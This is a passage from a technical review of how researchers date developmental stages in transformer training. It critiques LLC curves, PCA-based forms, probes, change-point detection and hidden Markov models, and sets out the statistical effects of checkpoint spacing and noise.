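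Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein measured how fast the steps of a linear model with 10,000 parameters shrank during training, fitted an exponential decay, and simulated a random walk with the same decay. The PCA plots of the walk and the training run looked very similar. Partial waves can therefore rule out a random walk with constant steps, but not one whose steps shrink as the model's did.

### Flat bottoms in the distance curves

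Hoogland and colleagues' unsmoothed distance curves use the full outputs, including the 22% of variance outside the top three components, so they contain information that the PC plots leave out. This makes the curves' flat bottoms look like better evidence, but the curves come from the same training run that the researchers had already used to choose the point from which they measured distance.

A random walk also gives a curve that looks flat at the bottom. Its expected squared distance from its own mean position is approximately

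$$\frac{n}{12}+\frac{(t-n/2)^2}{n}.$$

For a walk of 1,000 steps, this is 83 at the midpoint, 93 at steps 400 and 600, and 333 at the ends. The curve has an ordinary quadratic minimum, but it varies by only 4% of its full range across the middle fifth of the walk, so that part is easy to mistake for a flat stretch.

A researcher could test whether the minimum is quadratic or quartic by measuring how long the curve stays within some small height of it, then measuring again at 16 times that height. The stretch should become four times as long if the minimum is quadratic but only twice as long if it is quartic. Noise limits how small the first height can be, so the test works best for forms with a long influence range.

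A curve can even be truly flat without a form. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyzed a random walk in a bowl-shaped potential, where each step also pulls the walker back by a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from the minimum. In many dimensions the walker doesn't return to the minimum. It moves outward until the pull balances the noise, then wanders over a sphere of radius

$$r_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}.$$

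With $\alpha=0.001$, the walker settles about 22 step lengths from the minimum after roughly 500 steps. It then circles the minimum without reaching it, as a network is supposed to do at a form, but only because the noise balances the pull toward the minimum. Unless the bowl moves, the walker's distance from the minimum stays flat to the end and does not rise again as a network's distance does after a form.

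### Agreement between scores and forms

Finally, Hoogland and colleagues argue that the scores not at a peak or trough roughly match the form's coordinates, for example 64 against 61 and 109 against 99.

This check is much weaker than it looks. The center of an osculating circle always lies on the line through the curve's current point perpendicular to the direction of travel. When the second score peaks while the first is still changing, the path in a plot of the second score against the first is moving horizontally, so the center lies directly above or below the current point. The center's first coordinate therefore equals the current first score, whether or not the point is a vertex.

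In all six published comparisons, at least one of the other scores was near a peak or trough, so any smooth curve would have given close agreement. The gaps of 3 and 10 may reflect little more than how far those other scores were from their exact turning points. The two models have five forms with coordinates, which give fifteen scores. The other nine scores passed because they had a turning point nearby.

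An ideal random walk also passes this check perfectly at its midpoint, where its first and third scores are zero, matching the shared center at the origin, and its second score is at a trough. The published constraints therefore cannot distinguish a form from the midpoint of a random walk, although the inflection in the third plot can.

### A fair null test

A proper test would compare the real path with artificial paths that move by the same amounts at the same times.

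1. Run every checkpoint on the fixed inputs and record the change in outputs from each checkpoint to the next.
2. Build an artificial path by reversing the sign of each change at random and adding the changes up in their original order. This preserves the size of every change and the correlations between outputs, but removes any consistent direction.
3. Apply the same PCA and smoothing to the artificial path, and search for forms with a fixed, automated rule. The rule must state in advance how closely the turns and centers have to agree.
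4. Repeat this 999 times and count how many artificial paths match the real one, both in the number of forms and in how close they fall to the boundaries from the LLC curve.

If 49 of 999 artificial paths did at least as well as the language model, the p-value would be (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%. The artificial paths should use the real checkpoint times because the components depend on which checkpoints are used. Carroll and colleagues got fairly different curves from evenly spaced checkpoints than from logarithmically spaced ones.

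Reversing each change separately may make the test too easy to pass, because training often keeps moving in one direction for a while. A stricter version would reverse blocks of neighboring changes together and try several block lengths. If the forms stood out only against the version that reverses each change separately, they might reflect only steady drift.

Comparing several networks also provides a partial control. In the networks that Carroll and colleagues compared, the turn came later when there were more rules, which a shared training schedule cannot explain. But more rules could also change how quickly the outputs move, which would shift the turn of a random walk too. Each network would therefore need to be compared with its own artificial paths.

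Carroll and colleagues also explain that the first principal component of a time series typically reflects how far the process has developed. Their own first component followed general progress in this way. Because this is the default result, it is not evidence that PCA has identified a stage.

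## Probes of behavior and internal structure

A probe is easier to interpret than a turn in a PCA plot, because researchers choose in advance what the probe measures. The turn doesn't show what changed in the network, or whether anything did. With a probe, researchers still have to decide which point on its curve counts as the boundary, and that choice can shift the boundary by thousands of training steps.

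### Behavioral probes

Hoogland and colleagues used three measures of the language model's predictions. The *bigram score* compares these predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. Let $\tilde q(t'|t)$ be the share of cases in which token $t'$ follows token $t$, and let $p(t')$ be the probability that the network gives to $t'$ at a position where the current token is $t$. The score at that position is

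$$B=-\sum_{t'}\tilde q(t'|t)\,\log p(t'),$$

and the researchers average it over 5,000 fixed positions. It reaches its lowest possible value, the entropy of the bigram frequencies, only if the network reproduces those frequencies exactly.

If "York" follows "New" three times in four and "Jersey" follows it otherwise, a network that predicts 75% and 25% has a bigram score of 0.56, and one that predicts 50% for each scores 0.69. A network that infers from the rest of the text that the passage is about New York, and gives "York" 99%, scores 1.16. This is the worst score of the three, although the network may well be the best predictor. The bigram score therefore falls while a network learns bigrams and rises when it starts to use more context.

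The *n-gram score* tests whether the network has memorized common sequences of $n$ tokens. To find such sequences, Hoogland and colleagues took the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model, and split them with their own vocabulary of 5,000. They kept the first 1,000 that came out as $n$ pieces. The score is

$$\frac{\ell^{\,n}_{\text{test}}}{\ell^{\,n}_{\text{gram}}},$$

where the denominator is the loss on the last token of these sequences and the numerator is the loss at position $n$ of ordinary texts. Dividing should remove the effect of general improvement, but it does so only partly. If the two losses fall from 6 and 4 to 5 and 3, both have improved by 1, yet the score rises from 1.50 to 1.67.

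Olsson and colleagues define the *in-context learning score* as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If those losses are 4.6 and 5.0, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the extra context improves the network's predictions more. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

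For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues split this score in two. One part compares the first example with the fourth, and the other compares the fourth with the eighth. Four examples are roughly what it takes to pin down a rule made of four numbers, so the first part measures how well the network finds the rule and the second how well it refines its guess. They also tested the network on unusually large inputs, drawn from $\mathcal N(0,gI)$ with $g$ above 1, and divided the squared error by $g^2$. (That divisor suits a factor that multiplies the inputs themselves, whereas in this notation $g$ multiplies their variance.)

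### Structural probes

Two of the structural probes measure which tokens an attention head attends to. The *previous-token score* is a head's average attention from the last token of a random sequence to the token just before it. Using random tokens prevents memorized phrases from raising the score.

The *prefix-matching score* tests for induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show the network a random sequence of $m$ tokens twice in a row and compute

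$$\frac1m\sum_{i=m+1}^{2m}\alpha(i,\;i-m+1),$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention that the head at position $i$ pays to position $j$. With $m=50$, position 60 repeats position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should look at position 11, the token that came next last time. The appendix of Hoogland and colleagues describes the target as the earlier match itself, which would be position 10. Either the wording is a slip or their scores measure something slightly different.

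An attention head can attend strongly to the right token without copying it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examines an ordinarily trained model in which two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely.

The composition score that Wang and colleagues used to study the multigram circuit compares two weight matrices. For a head $h_1$ in the first layer, the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes into the network's running state. For a head $h_2$ in the second layer, the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines what it reads when it decides where to look. The score is

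$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the first head writes only to one coordinate and the second reads only a different one, the score is 0. If both use the same single coordinate, it is 1. Two unrelated heads in the language model, whose running state has 256 dimensions, would typically score about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06.

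Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the network uses word order by setting its positional embeddings to zero and measuring how much the loss rose at 13 positions from the 1st to the 1,000th.

*Attention entropy* measures how widely a head spreads its attention. At position $k$ it is

$$\hat H_k=-\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{j\le k}\alpha(k,j)\log_2\alpha(k,j).$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over eight tokens scores 1, one that splits it evenly between two of them scores 1/3, and one that attends to a single token scores 0. A second measure, *attention variability*, is zero when the head's attention pattern is the same for every input.

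The last structural probe tracks the weights of *layer normalization*, a step that standardizes the 64 numbers in the regression transformer's running state and multiplies each by a learned weight $\gamma_i$. Just before the output, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{64}W_i\,(\gamma_i z_i+\beta_i)+b,$$

where $z_i$ are the standardized numbers. If $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ both go to zero, $W_i$ can take any value without changing the prediction. Each weight freed in this way can lower the LLC by up to 1/2. Strictly, this requires exact zeros, and in practice the researchers count how many weights have a magnitude below 0.1.

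### What the language model learns, stage by stage

During LM1, the language model learns bigrams. Its bigram score reaches a minimum at step 900, near the end of the stage, only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. The model also gets better at predicting word endings, such as the second half of "des|ire". This boundary may be prominent partly because the vocabulary is small. With 5,000 tokens, each common pair appears often, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary would blur the plateau.

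Removing the positional embeddings makes almost no difference before step 900, since a network that relies on the current token alone doesn't use positions. From the start of LM2, removing them makes the predictions worse. The n-gram scores for three and four tokens also rise steeply during LM2.

In a one-layer version of the model, the bigram score is also lowest at step 900, and the positional embeddings and n-gram scores start to matter at the same checkpoint. The probes therefore place this change at the same step in both models. But the one-layer model's LLC curve has an extra plateau at step 400, so step 900 is its second boundary rather than its first. The curve falls between these two steps, and nobody has explained why.

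The induction circuit takes up most of the next two stages, but its history starts earlier.

| Probe | First sign | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of heads 0:1 and 0:4 with 1:6 and 1:7 | about step 2,000, in LM2 | steps 2,000 to 17,000, with a change of pace near 8,500 |
| Previous-token score in layer 0 | slight rise in LM2 | LM3 and LM4 |
| Prefix-matching score of 1:6 and 1:7 | LM4 | LM4 |
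| In-context learning score | LM4 | LM4 |

The early composition clearly precedes the induction pattern in the second-layer heads, which does not appear until LM4. Hoogland and colleagues write that the composition precedes any measurable change in outputs or attention, but this is a slight overstatement because they also report an early rise in previous-token attention.

The date of the circuit's formation depends on the measure used. Its onset in the weights is at step 2,000, the clear rise in previous-token attention is at step 6,500, the rise in prefix matching comes after step 8,500, and the circuit is complete by about step 17,000. All four dates are reasonable, and they fall in three different stages. The earliest depends on hindsight, because 64 pairs of heads could have composed and only the finished network shows which four were worth following.

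LM3 is the least understood of the four interpreted stages. The previous-token heads sharpen during this stage, but this doesn't explain why the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues only suggest that interactions between heads may be involved. Their probes show nothing significant in LM5.

### What the regression transformer learns

During stage LR1, which ends at step 1,000, the regression transformer learns to ignore the context. Its average squared prediction shrinks to 0.1 slightly after the stage ends. The rules average out to zero, so zero is the best prediction that doesn't use the examples.

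Small outputs could also just be a side effect of early training. Hoogland and colleagues ruled this out with networks that saw a fixed list of rules, whose average was not exactly zero. Every one of these networks came closer to the prediction of the average rule than to a prediction of zero. (They had a higher learning rate and, by mistake, lacked one of the usual weight matrices, so they are not exact copies of the main model.)

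In-context learning appears in LR2. When the network first improves on the early examples of a sequence, it temporarily gets worse on the later ones. Its behavior on unusual inputs changes several more times.

| Change in the probe | Steps |
|---|---|
| Average squared prediction reaches its minimum | just after 1,000 |
| Outputs shrink on unusually large or small inputs | 1,000–4,000 |
| Performance recovers on moderately large inputs | 4,000–23,000 |
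| Gain from the fifth to eighth examples levels off | about 23,000 |
| Error grows on inputs with $g$ above about 3 | 75,000–130,000 |
| Gain from the first four examples | still growing at the end of training |

Behavioral changes occur near the LLC boundaries at steps 1,000 and 126,000. Nothing in the table begins or ends near the other two boundaries, at 40,000 and 320,000, and the change at 23,000 falls well inside LR2. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the extra changes as possible substages.

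The structural probes partly fill the gap at 40,000. Late in LR2, the matrix that brings examples into the network nearly loses one of its five dimensions. Four dimensions come to explain roughly 24% each of the variance in the network's state and the fifth only 2.9%, which means the network is storing inputs and answers in the same directions. Around the same time, several heads settle on fixed patterns that hardly depend on the input, such as always attending to the previous answer, and their entropy and variability fall together.

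Through LR3 and LR4, a large share of the normalization weights before the output go to zero, and in LR4 the collapse spreads to earlier layers. The network's output eventually depends on only a handful of dimensions. This happens without weight decay, the usual technique for shrinking weights, so the collapse must come from the optimizer or the architecture. It is a plausible reason for the falling LLC, but it starts before the end of LR2 in some layers, so it doesn't locate the boundary precisely.

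### Turning a curve into a date

A probe's date depends on the rule for reading it. The bigram score has a minimum, so its date is easy to define. Most probes rise from one level to another, and then there are several candidates. Take a score that follows

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-10{,}000)/1{,}000}}.$$

The curve gives four possible dates for its rise, spread over 4,400 steps. It crosses 10% at about step 7,800, is steepest at step 10,000, and crosses 90% at about step 12,200. The tangent at its steepest point meets zero at step 8,000, close to where someone fitting straight lines would see the rise begin.

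Aoyama and colleagues use the straight-line method. They fit a piecewise-linear curve to the prefix-matching score and take its first *knot*, the point where the first two line segments meet, as the moment when induction heads emerge. This separates the timing of the change from its speed. When they raised the share of training passages with repeated bigrams, the score rose more steeply after the knot, but the knot did not shift significantly. Using the step where the score crosses a threshold would confuse timing with speed. If two scores start to rise from zero at step 2,000, one by 0.1 per 1,000 steps and the other by 0.2, they cross 0.4 at steps 6,000 and 4,000, and the second network seems to have started earlier.

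With dates defined this way, Aoyama and colleagues found a simple law for the number of updates before induction heads emerge,

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per batch and $C$ the length of each text in tokens. Translated into training tokens, the predictions correlate with the observed dates at 0.986, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For the two-layer language model, with $B=100$ and $C=1{,}024$, the formula gives about 1,400 updates. Its prefix-matching scores rise only after 8,500. The model has a much smaller vocabulary than the networks behind the law, which Aoyama and colleagues expect to matter, and its architecture and data differ as well. The gap is too wide for the choice between knot and midpoint to explain all of it.

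*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that many heads' prefix-matching scores rise sharply early in training and then decay. A date based on the peak would then describe a different event from a date based on when the score reaches a lasting level.

Two dates can describe a developmental change better than one. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) mark a first turning point where a curve begins to rise and a second where it levels off. For Pythia models, they compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million training tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion.

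They also measured how similar each word's internal representation was to its final version. This similarity rose sharply only after 1 billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion, and they conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But similarity to the final checkpoint is always highest at the final checkpoint. It would keep rising until the end even if the representations merely drifted at a steady pace, so part of the delay may come from the choice of measure.

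### Change-point detection

Instead of reading a date off a curve, researchers can let an algorithm divide it. In penalized change-point detection, the algorithm looks for the boundaries $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ that minimize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\;\sum_{t=\tau_k+1}^{\tau_{k+1}}\left(y_t-\bar y_k\right)^2+\rho K,$$

where $y_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$, $\bar y_k$ is the average score within segment $k$, and $\tau_0$ and $\tau_{K+1}$ are the two ends of the series. The first part rewards segments in which the score stays close to its average. The penalty $\rho$ is the price of each boundary.

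The number of stages found depends on the penalty for each boundary as well as on the network. Suppose six checkpoints have scores of 1, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 8. With no boundary, the squared deviations add up to 61.5. A boundary after the third checkpoint cuts this to 1.33, a second boundary after the second checkpoint cuts it to 0.67, and a third after the fourth checkpoint cuts it to 0. With a penalty of 2 per boundary, the totals for zero to three boundaries are 61.5, 3.33, 4.67 and 6, so the algorithm selects one boundary. With a penalty of 0.5 it selects three, and with a penalty above about 60 it selects none.

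The formula also assumes that a score is flat within each stage. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a penalty of 2, it reports boundaries after the second and fourth checkpoints, even though the score rises evenly throughout. Sloping segments are a better choice when a researcher suspects a steady trend.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT, a fast change-point detection algorithm, to a score computed at 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The score is the steepness of a curve fitted to the accuracy of small classifiers that read the network's internal states. PELT places a boundary at step 256, where the average score jumps from about 40 to 66. Each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints, so the analysis could not have found a shorter stage.

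In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor show how much the method used to date a change matters. They trained a model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical categories with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in every pair breaks a rule. They tracked the gap between the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on the correct and incorrect sentences, and dated the change in each category with two methods. The first picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average gap after it and the average gap before it. The second, from the software library *ruptures*, minimizes a penalized cost that responds to any change in the distribution of values.

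| Model's preference | Categories | Average date, difference of means | Average date, penalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the nine categories in the middle row, the two dates are more than 13,000 steps apart in a run of 30,800. One reason is that a plain difference of means tends to be largest near the ends of the run. For a straight line, the difference is the same at every split, so noise determines which split is chosen. For a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, such as 0, 4, 6, 7, the difference is largest at the first split. Many of the first method's dates fall at step 350, the second checkpoint, or at step 20,000 or later. The squared-error cost avoids most of this bias because it multiplies the squared difference by $t(T-t)/T$,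 which is largest in the middle of the run. Here $t$ is the number of checkpoints before the split and $T$ is the total number.

Both dates for the middle row could still be meaningful if the gap began to move near step 7,000 and took until step 20,000 to change sign. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model settles most of its grammatical preferences, including the wrong ones, around step 6,000. Only the penalized dates support this conclusion.

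### Thresholds that make smooth progress look abrupt

The score on the ten-token test described earlier jumps even though the network improves steadily, and single-token accuracy can mislead in the same way. Aoyama and colleagues tested how well a model with 125 million parameters continued a repeated random sequence, measuring both accuracy and the correct token's average rank among all 50,257 tokens. The average rank improved first, and accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy on a token stays at zero even after the correct token has climbed from last place to second, which is nearly all the possible improvement in rank.

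How abrupt the jump in accuracy looks depends on the test items. A token's *margin* is the amount by which its score exceeds that of its strongest rival, and the network gets an item right when the correct token's margin is above zero. Suppose the average margin rises by 1 every 1,000 steps. If the margins are spread around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy climbs from 2% to 98% in about 2,000 steps. With a standard deviation of 3, the same climb takes about 12,000 steps, even though the network learns at the same speed.

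Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this criticism of claims that large models gain abilities suddenly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to answer it with vocabulary statistics. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and classed each word it produced as correct if it appears in the training text and wrong if it doesn't. Several statistics changed together between about 230 and 250 on their training axis, which they label both in steps and in epochs, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The variety of wrong words peaked and then fell sharply, and the average length of correct words began to rise from 1.5 characters to 2.5.

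Their main statistic is the *index of dispersion*, the variance of the number of correct words in a window of 21 words, divided by its mean. It equals 1 for events that occur independently and rarely. Over training, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose toward 1 for incorrect ones, which Hong and Hong interpret as a shift from random to orderly use of vocabulary. But the count can't exceed 21, and this alone produces the effect. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, the index is

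$$\frac{21p(1-p)}{21p}=1-p$$

for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The reported flip therefore needs no change in how the words are arranged. The model did learn to write words during this period, and the word lengths help to date it, but the dispersion index adds little independent support for a phase transition.

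### Hidden Markov models of training

All these methods start from a behavior or structure that someone has thought of measuring. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, instead computed 14 general statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size, their variance and the largest amount by which a layer can stretch its input. They then fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that training moves between a small number of unobserved states. If $s_t$ is the state at checkpoint $t$ and $z_t$ the list of statistics, the model is

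$$p(s,z)=\prod_t p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\;\mathcal N(z_t;\,\mu_{s_t},\Sigma_{s_t}).$$

Each state has its own typical values $\mu$ and pattern of variation $\Sigma$, and a boundary falls wherever the most plausible state changes. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states by applying the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters, to held-out runs.

The method works best for comparing runs. In 40 runs of a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, some went straight from the first state to the one in which they solved the task, while others passed through one or two states in between. The time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variance in how long the runs took to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and the runs that pass through it tend to learn more slowly.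 When they added layer normalization and reduced the batch size, the network learned about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared.

The boundaries are harder to interpret. In the original addition task, the network memorizes its training examples long before it can solve new ones, but this well-known transition takes place entirely within the first state. Networks learning to classify CIFAR-100 images changed smoothly, with the size of their weights growing throughout, yet the model still divided their training into five states. Like the penalized cost, the model describes each stage by a fixed average, so it has to split a steady drift into separate stages.

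van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the analysis at a larger scale, with ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia. They used five states throughout, which gives four boundaries.

| Parameters | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
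| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The steps are averages over runs, and the paper's discussion places several of these transitions much earlier than its table does. For the four smaller sizes, the timing of the transitions varied by no more than about 3,500 steps between runs. For the largest, the timing of the first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps, even with two failed runs excluded.

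The boundaries fall at similar steps in different runs, but this would also happen if the weights drifted steadily. In the smallest model, the boundaries divide the last 138,000 steps into stretches of 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. One would expect such nearly equal stretches if the weights changed gradually and the segmentation method had to place boundaries somewhere.

The probe results suggest different timing for the developmental stages. The models began to give better-than-random answers around step 1,000, and classifiers that read grammar and meaning from their internal states improved most between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Only the first boundary falls in that period, and in the largest model none does. Van der Wal and colleagues hoped to link state changes to the formation of circuits, but they concluded that this would probably require experiments that intervene in training.

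The hidden Markov model did help with the two failed runs. Both entered the third state too early, well before their accuracy dropped, and never reached the fourth. Its value as a warning is limited, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

### Probes compared with general indicators

Hoogland and colleagues describe the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to probes, because it can detect a change nobody thought to look for. Hidden Markov models and essential dynamics can do this too. With all three methods, someone then has to find out what changed, and may fail. For example, the LLC's fall in LM3 and its fall between steps 400 and 900 in the one-layer model are still unexplained.

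Probes can show what changed, but flat probe results are poor evidence that nothing changed. None of the probes for the language model would have detected that it treats repeated spaces separately, which researchers later found through susceptibilities. Probes are also easiest to design for a network whose final abilities are already known, so they suit small, well-studied models better than new ones.

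General indicators also depend on researchers' choices. Hu and colleagues picked their 14 statistics by hand, and an LLC depends on the data and sampling settings. When Hu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to a single statistic, the size of the weights, the number of states selected for the addition task rose from 6 to 15.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a probe and a general indicator to choose checkpoints worth studying in three models with about a billion parameters each. The probe was accuracy on subject–verb agreement, which they plotted next to the general indicator, the similarity between the internal activations of every pair of checkpoints.

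| Model | Checkpoints chosen, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between the first and third of these checkpoints, and the activations changed sharply over the same interval. In OLMo, accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Using accuracy alone to locate boundaries would have meant counting everything after 33 billion tokens as one finished stage.

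Bayazit and colleagues then used a *crosscoder*, a network that learns one shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints, to look for what had changed. In Pythia, some features that mattered for agreement at 1 billion tokens responded to word fragments such as "-ists". By 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and at 286 billion it relied on other features, which responded to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs. The crosscoder compared only the selected checkpoints, so it could not identify the step at which each feature appeared.

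## Checkpoint spacing, noise and smoothing

No method can date a change more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows, and noise and smoothing add further uncertainty. These problems are worst for the LLC curve because its stage boundaries depend on slopes, which magnify small errors.

Hoogland and colleagues use a program to find the boundaries. It fits a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, computes the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marks the steps where the slope is zero or comes closest to zero within a chosen tolerance. They list four choices that affect the result: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against $t$ or $\log t$, and the tolerance. Once these are set, the program finds the boundaries without further human judgment, but the stages it finds could change if the settings do.

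### Time scale and tolerance

The two slopes are related by

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

so they are zero at the same steps. The time scale therefore can't move a boundary where the fitted curve peaks or bottoms out. Four of the eight published boundaries are of this kind: steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression transformer. The other four (900 and 17,000, 1,000 and 126,000) lie between two rising stages or two falling ones. There the slope may only come close to zero, so these boundaries can depend on both the time scale and the tolerance.

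For example, let $u$ be the training step in thousands, and suppose the LLC rises by $1+(u-10)^2/10$ per thousand steps. Its slope has a local minimum at step 10,000 when plotted against ordinary time, but near step 9,460 when plotted against log time.

The time scale also changes what a given tolerance means. A steady rise of 1 per 1,000 steps has a log-time slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000. Hoogland and colleagues chose log time because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training progresses. The looser tolerance they tried on the regression transformer added candidate boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000 and 80,000, besides the one at 220,000.

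### What a checkpoint schedule can resolve

Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of the language model but mostly analyzed every tenth one, which leaves gaps of 100 steps. Of the regression transformer's 190 checkpoints, 100 are evenly spaced and 90 are logarithmically spaced. If the logarithmic checkpoints run from step 1 to the end of training, each comes about 16% later than the one before, and they are closer together than the evenly spaced ones until about step 30,000.

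| Boundary | Typical gap between checkpoints | Gap as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 900 | 100 steps | 11% |
| Language model, 6,500 | 100 | 1.5% |
| Language model, 17,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Regression transformer, 1,000 | about 150 | 15% |
| Regression transformer, 40,000 | up to 5,000 | 12% |
| Regression transformer, 126,000 | up to 5,000 | 4% |

Many researchers must use checkpoints that someone else saved. Pythia's public checkpoints are at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000th step. If the language model had used this schedule, the boundary at step 900 would fall in the gap between 512 and 1,000. Stage LM3, which runs from 6,500 to 8,500, would contain only the checkpoints at 7,000 and 8,000. The LLC falls by 1.57 during this stage, and if that fall followed half a cosine wave from peak to trough, the LLC values at the two checkpoints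 would differ by only 1.1.

This is only an illustration, because the language model reads about 100,000 tokens per training step and Pythia reads about 2 million. If development depended on the number of tokens, LM3 would run from about step 317 to step 415 of a Pythia run and contain no checkpoints. The law that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads falls between converting by steps and converting by tokens. It would put LM3 between steps 1,800 and 2,300, with one checkpoint inside.

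The search algorithm can lower the resolution further. Manna and colleagues saved their model at irregular intervals, more often early in training. In their table of grammatical categories that the model eventually gets right, the penalized method dates every change to one of five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 or 9,750. Their other method placed two changes at step 6,350, so they had a checkpoint there too, and the penalized search probably skipped many of the available checkpoints. An average date near step 6,000 therefore comes from possible dates 1,350 to 1,950 steps apart, and no category in the table changed at step 6,000 itself.

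Their checkpoint schedule also affects how they classify the categories. They define "early" as the first 30% of checkpoints rather than the first 30% of training steps. Saving more checkpoints near the start would shorten the early period and could move a category from one group to another.

### Why slopes are noisy

For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.2 between LLC estimates made with different random seeds, averaged over training. This is small compared with the rise of 149 during LR2, but it has a large effect on the slope.

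Suppose the errors are independent and each checkpoint comes 10% later than the one before. The difference between two neighboring estimates then has a standard error of $4.2\sqrt2$, or 5.9, and the slope has a standard error of

$$\frac{4.2\sqrt2}{\ln 1.1}\approx 62$$

per unit of log time. (One unit multiplies the training step by about 2.7.) During stage LR3, the LLC falls by 12.3 between steps 40,000 and 126,000, a mean slope of

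$$\frac{-12.3}{\ln(126/40)}\approx -10.7.$$

The error is nearly six times the size of the slope, so even if the LLC fell steadily throughout the stage, about 43% of the slopes between neighboring checkpoints would come out positive.

Placing the checkpoints closer together makes each of these slopes noisier. At a spacing of 1%, the error is about 600. Extra checkpoints help only when researchers combine them, for instance by fitting a straight line. With $n$ checkpoints spaced $h$ apart in log time and an error of $\sigma$ per estimate, the slope of the line has a standard error of

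$$\frac{\sigma}{h}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

| Checkpoints in the fit | Last step divided by first | Error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Thirteen checkpoints cover almost all of LR3. A line fitted to them would show the fall clearly, at more than three times its standard error, but it would average over the whole stage and so couldn't show where the slope changed. Testing the candidate boundary at step 80,000 would require comparing the slopes on either side, using about seven checkpoints before it and five after it. Those slopes would have errors of about 8 and 14, respectively.

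The actual schedule has about 25 checkpoints in LR3, which would reduce the error for the whole stage to about 2.6.

Noise matters most where the LLC hardly changes. In the language model's last stage, LM5, the LLC rises by only 1.77, a mean slope of 1.6, so a small error can make the slope appear to cross zero. Hoogland and colleagues found that their procedure split LM5 further in three of five training runs. They note that the estimates are noisy late in training and draw no conclusions from possible further stages in the main run. The repeat runs also used fewer sampling chains, which increases the noise. If the chains are independent, using a quarter as many doubles the error.

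### Reusing random seeds

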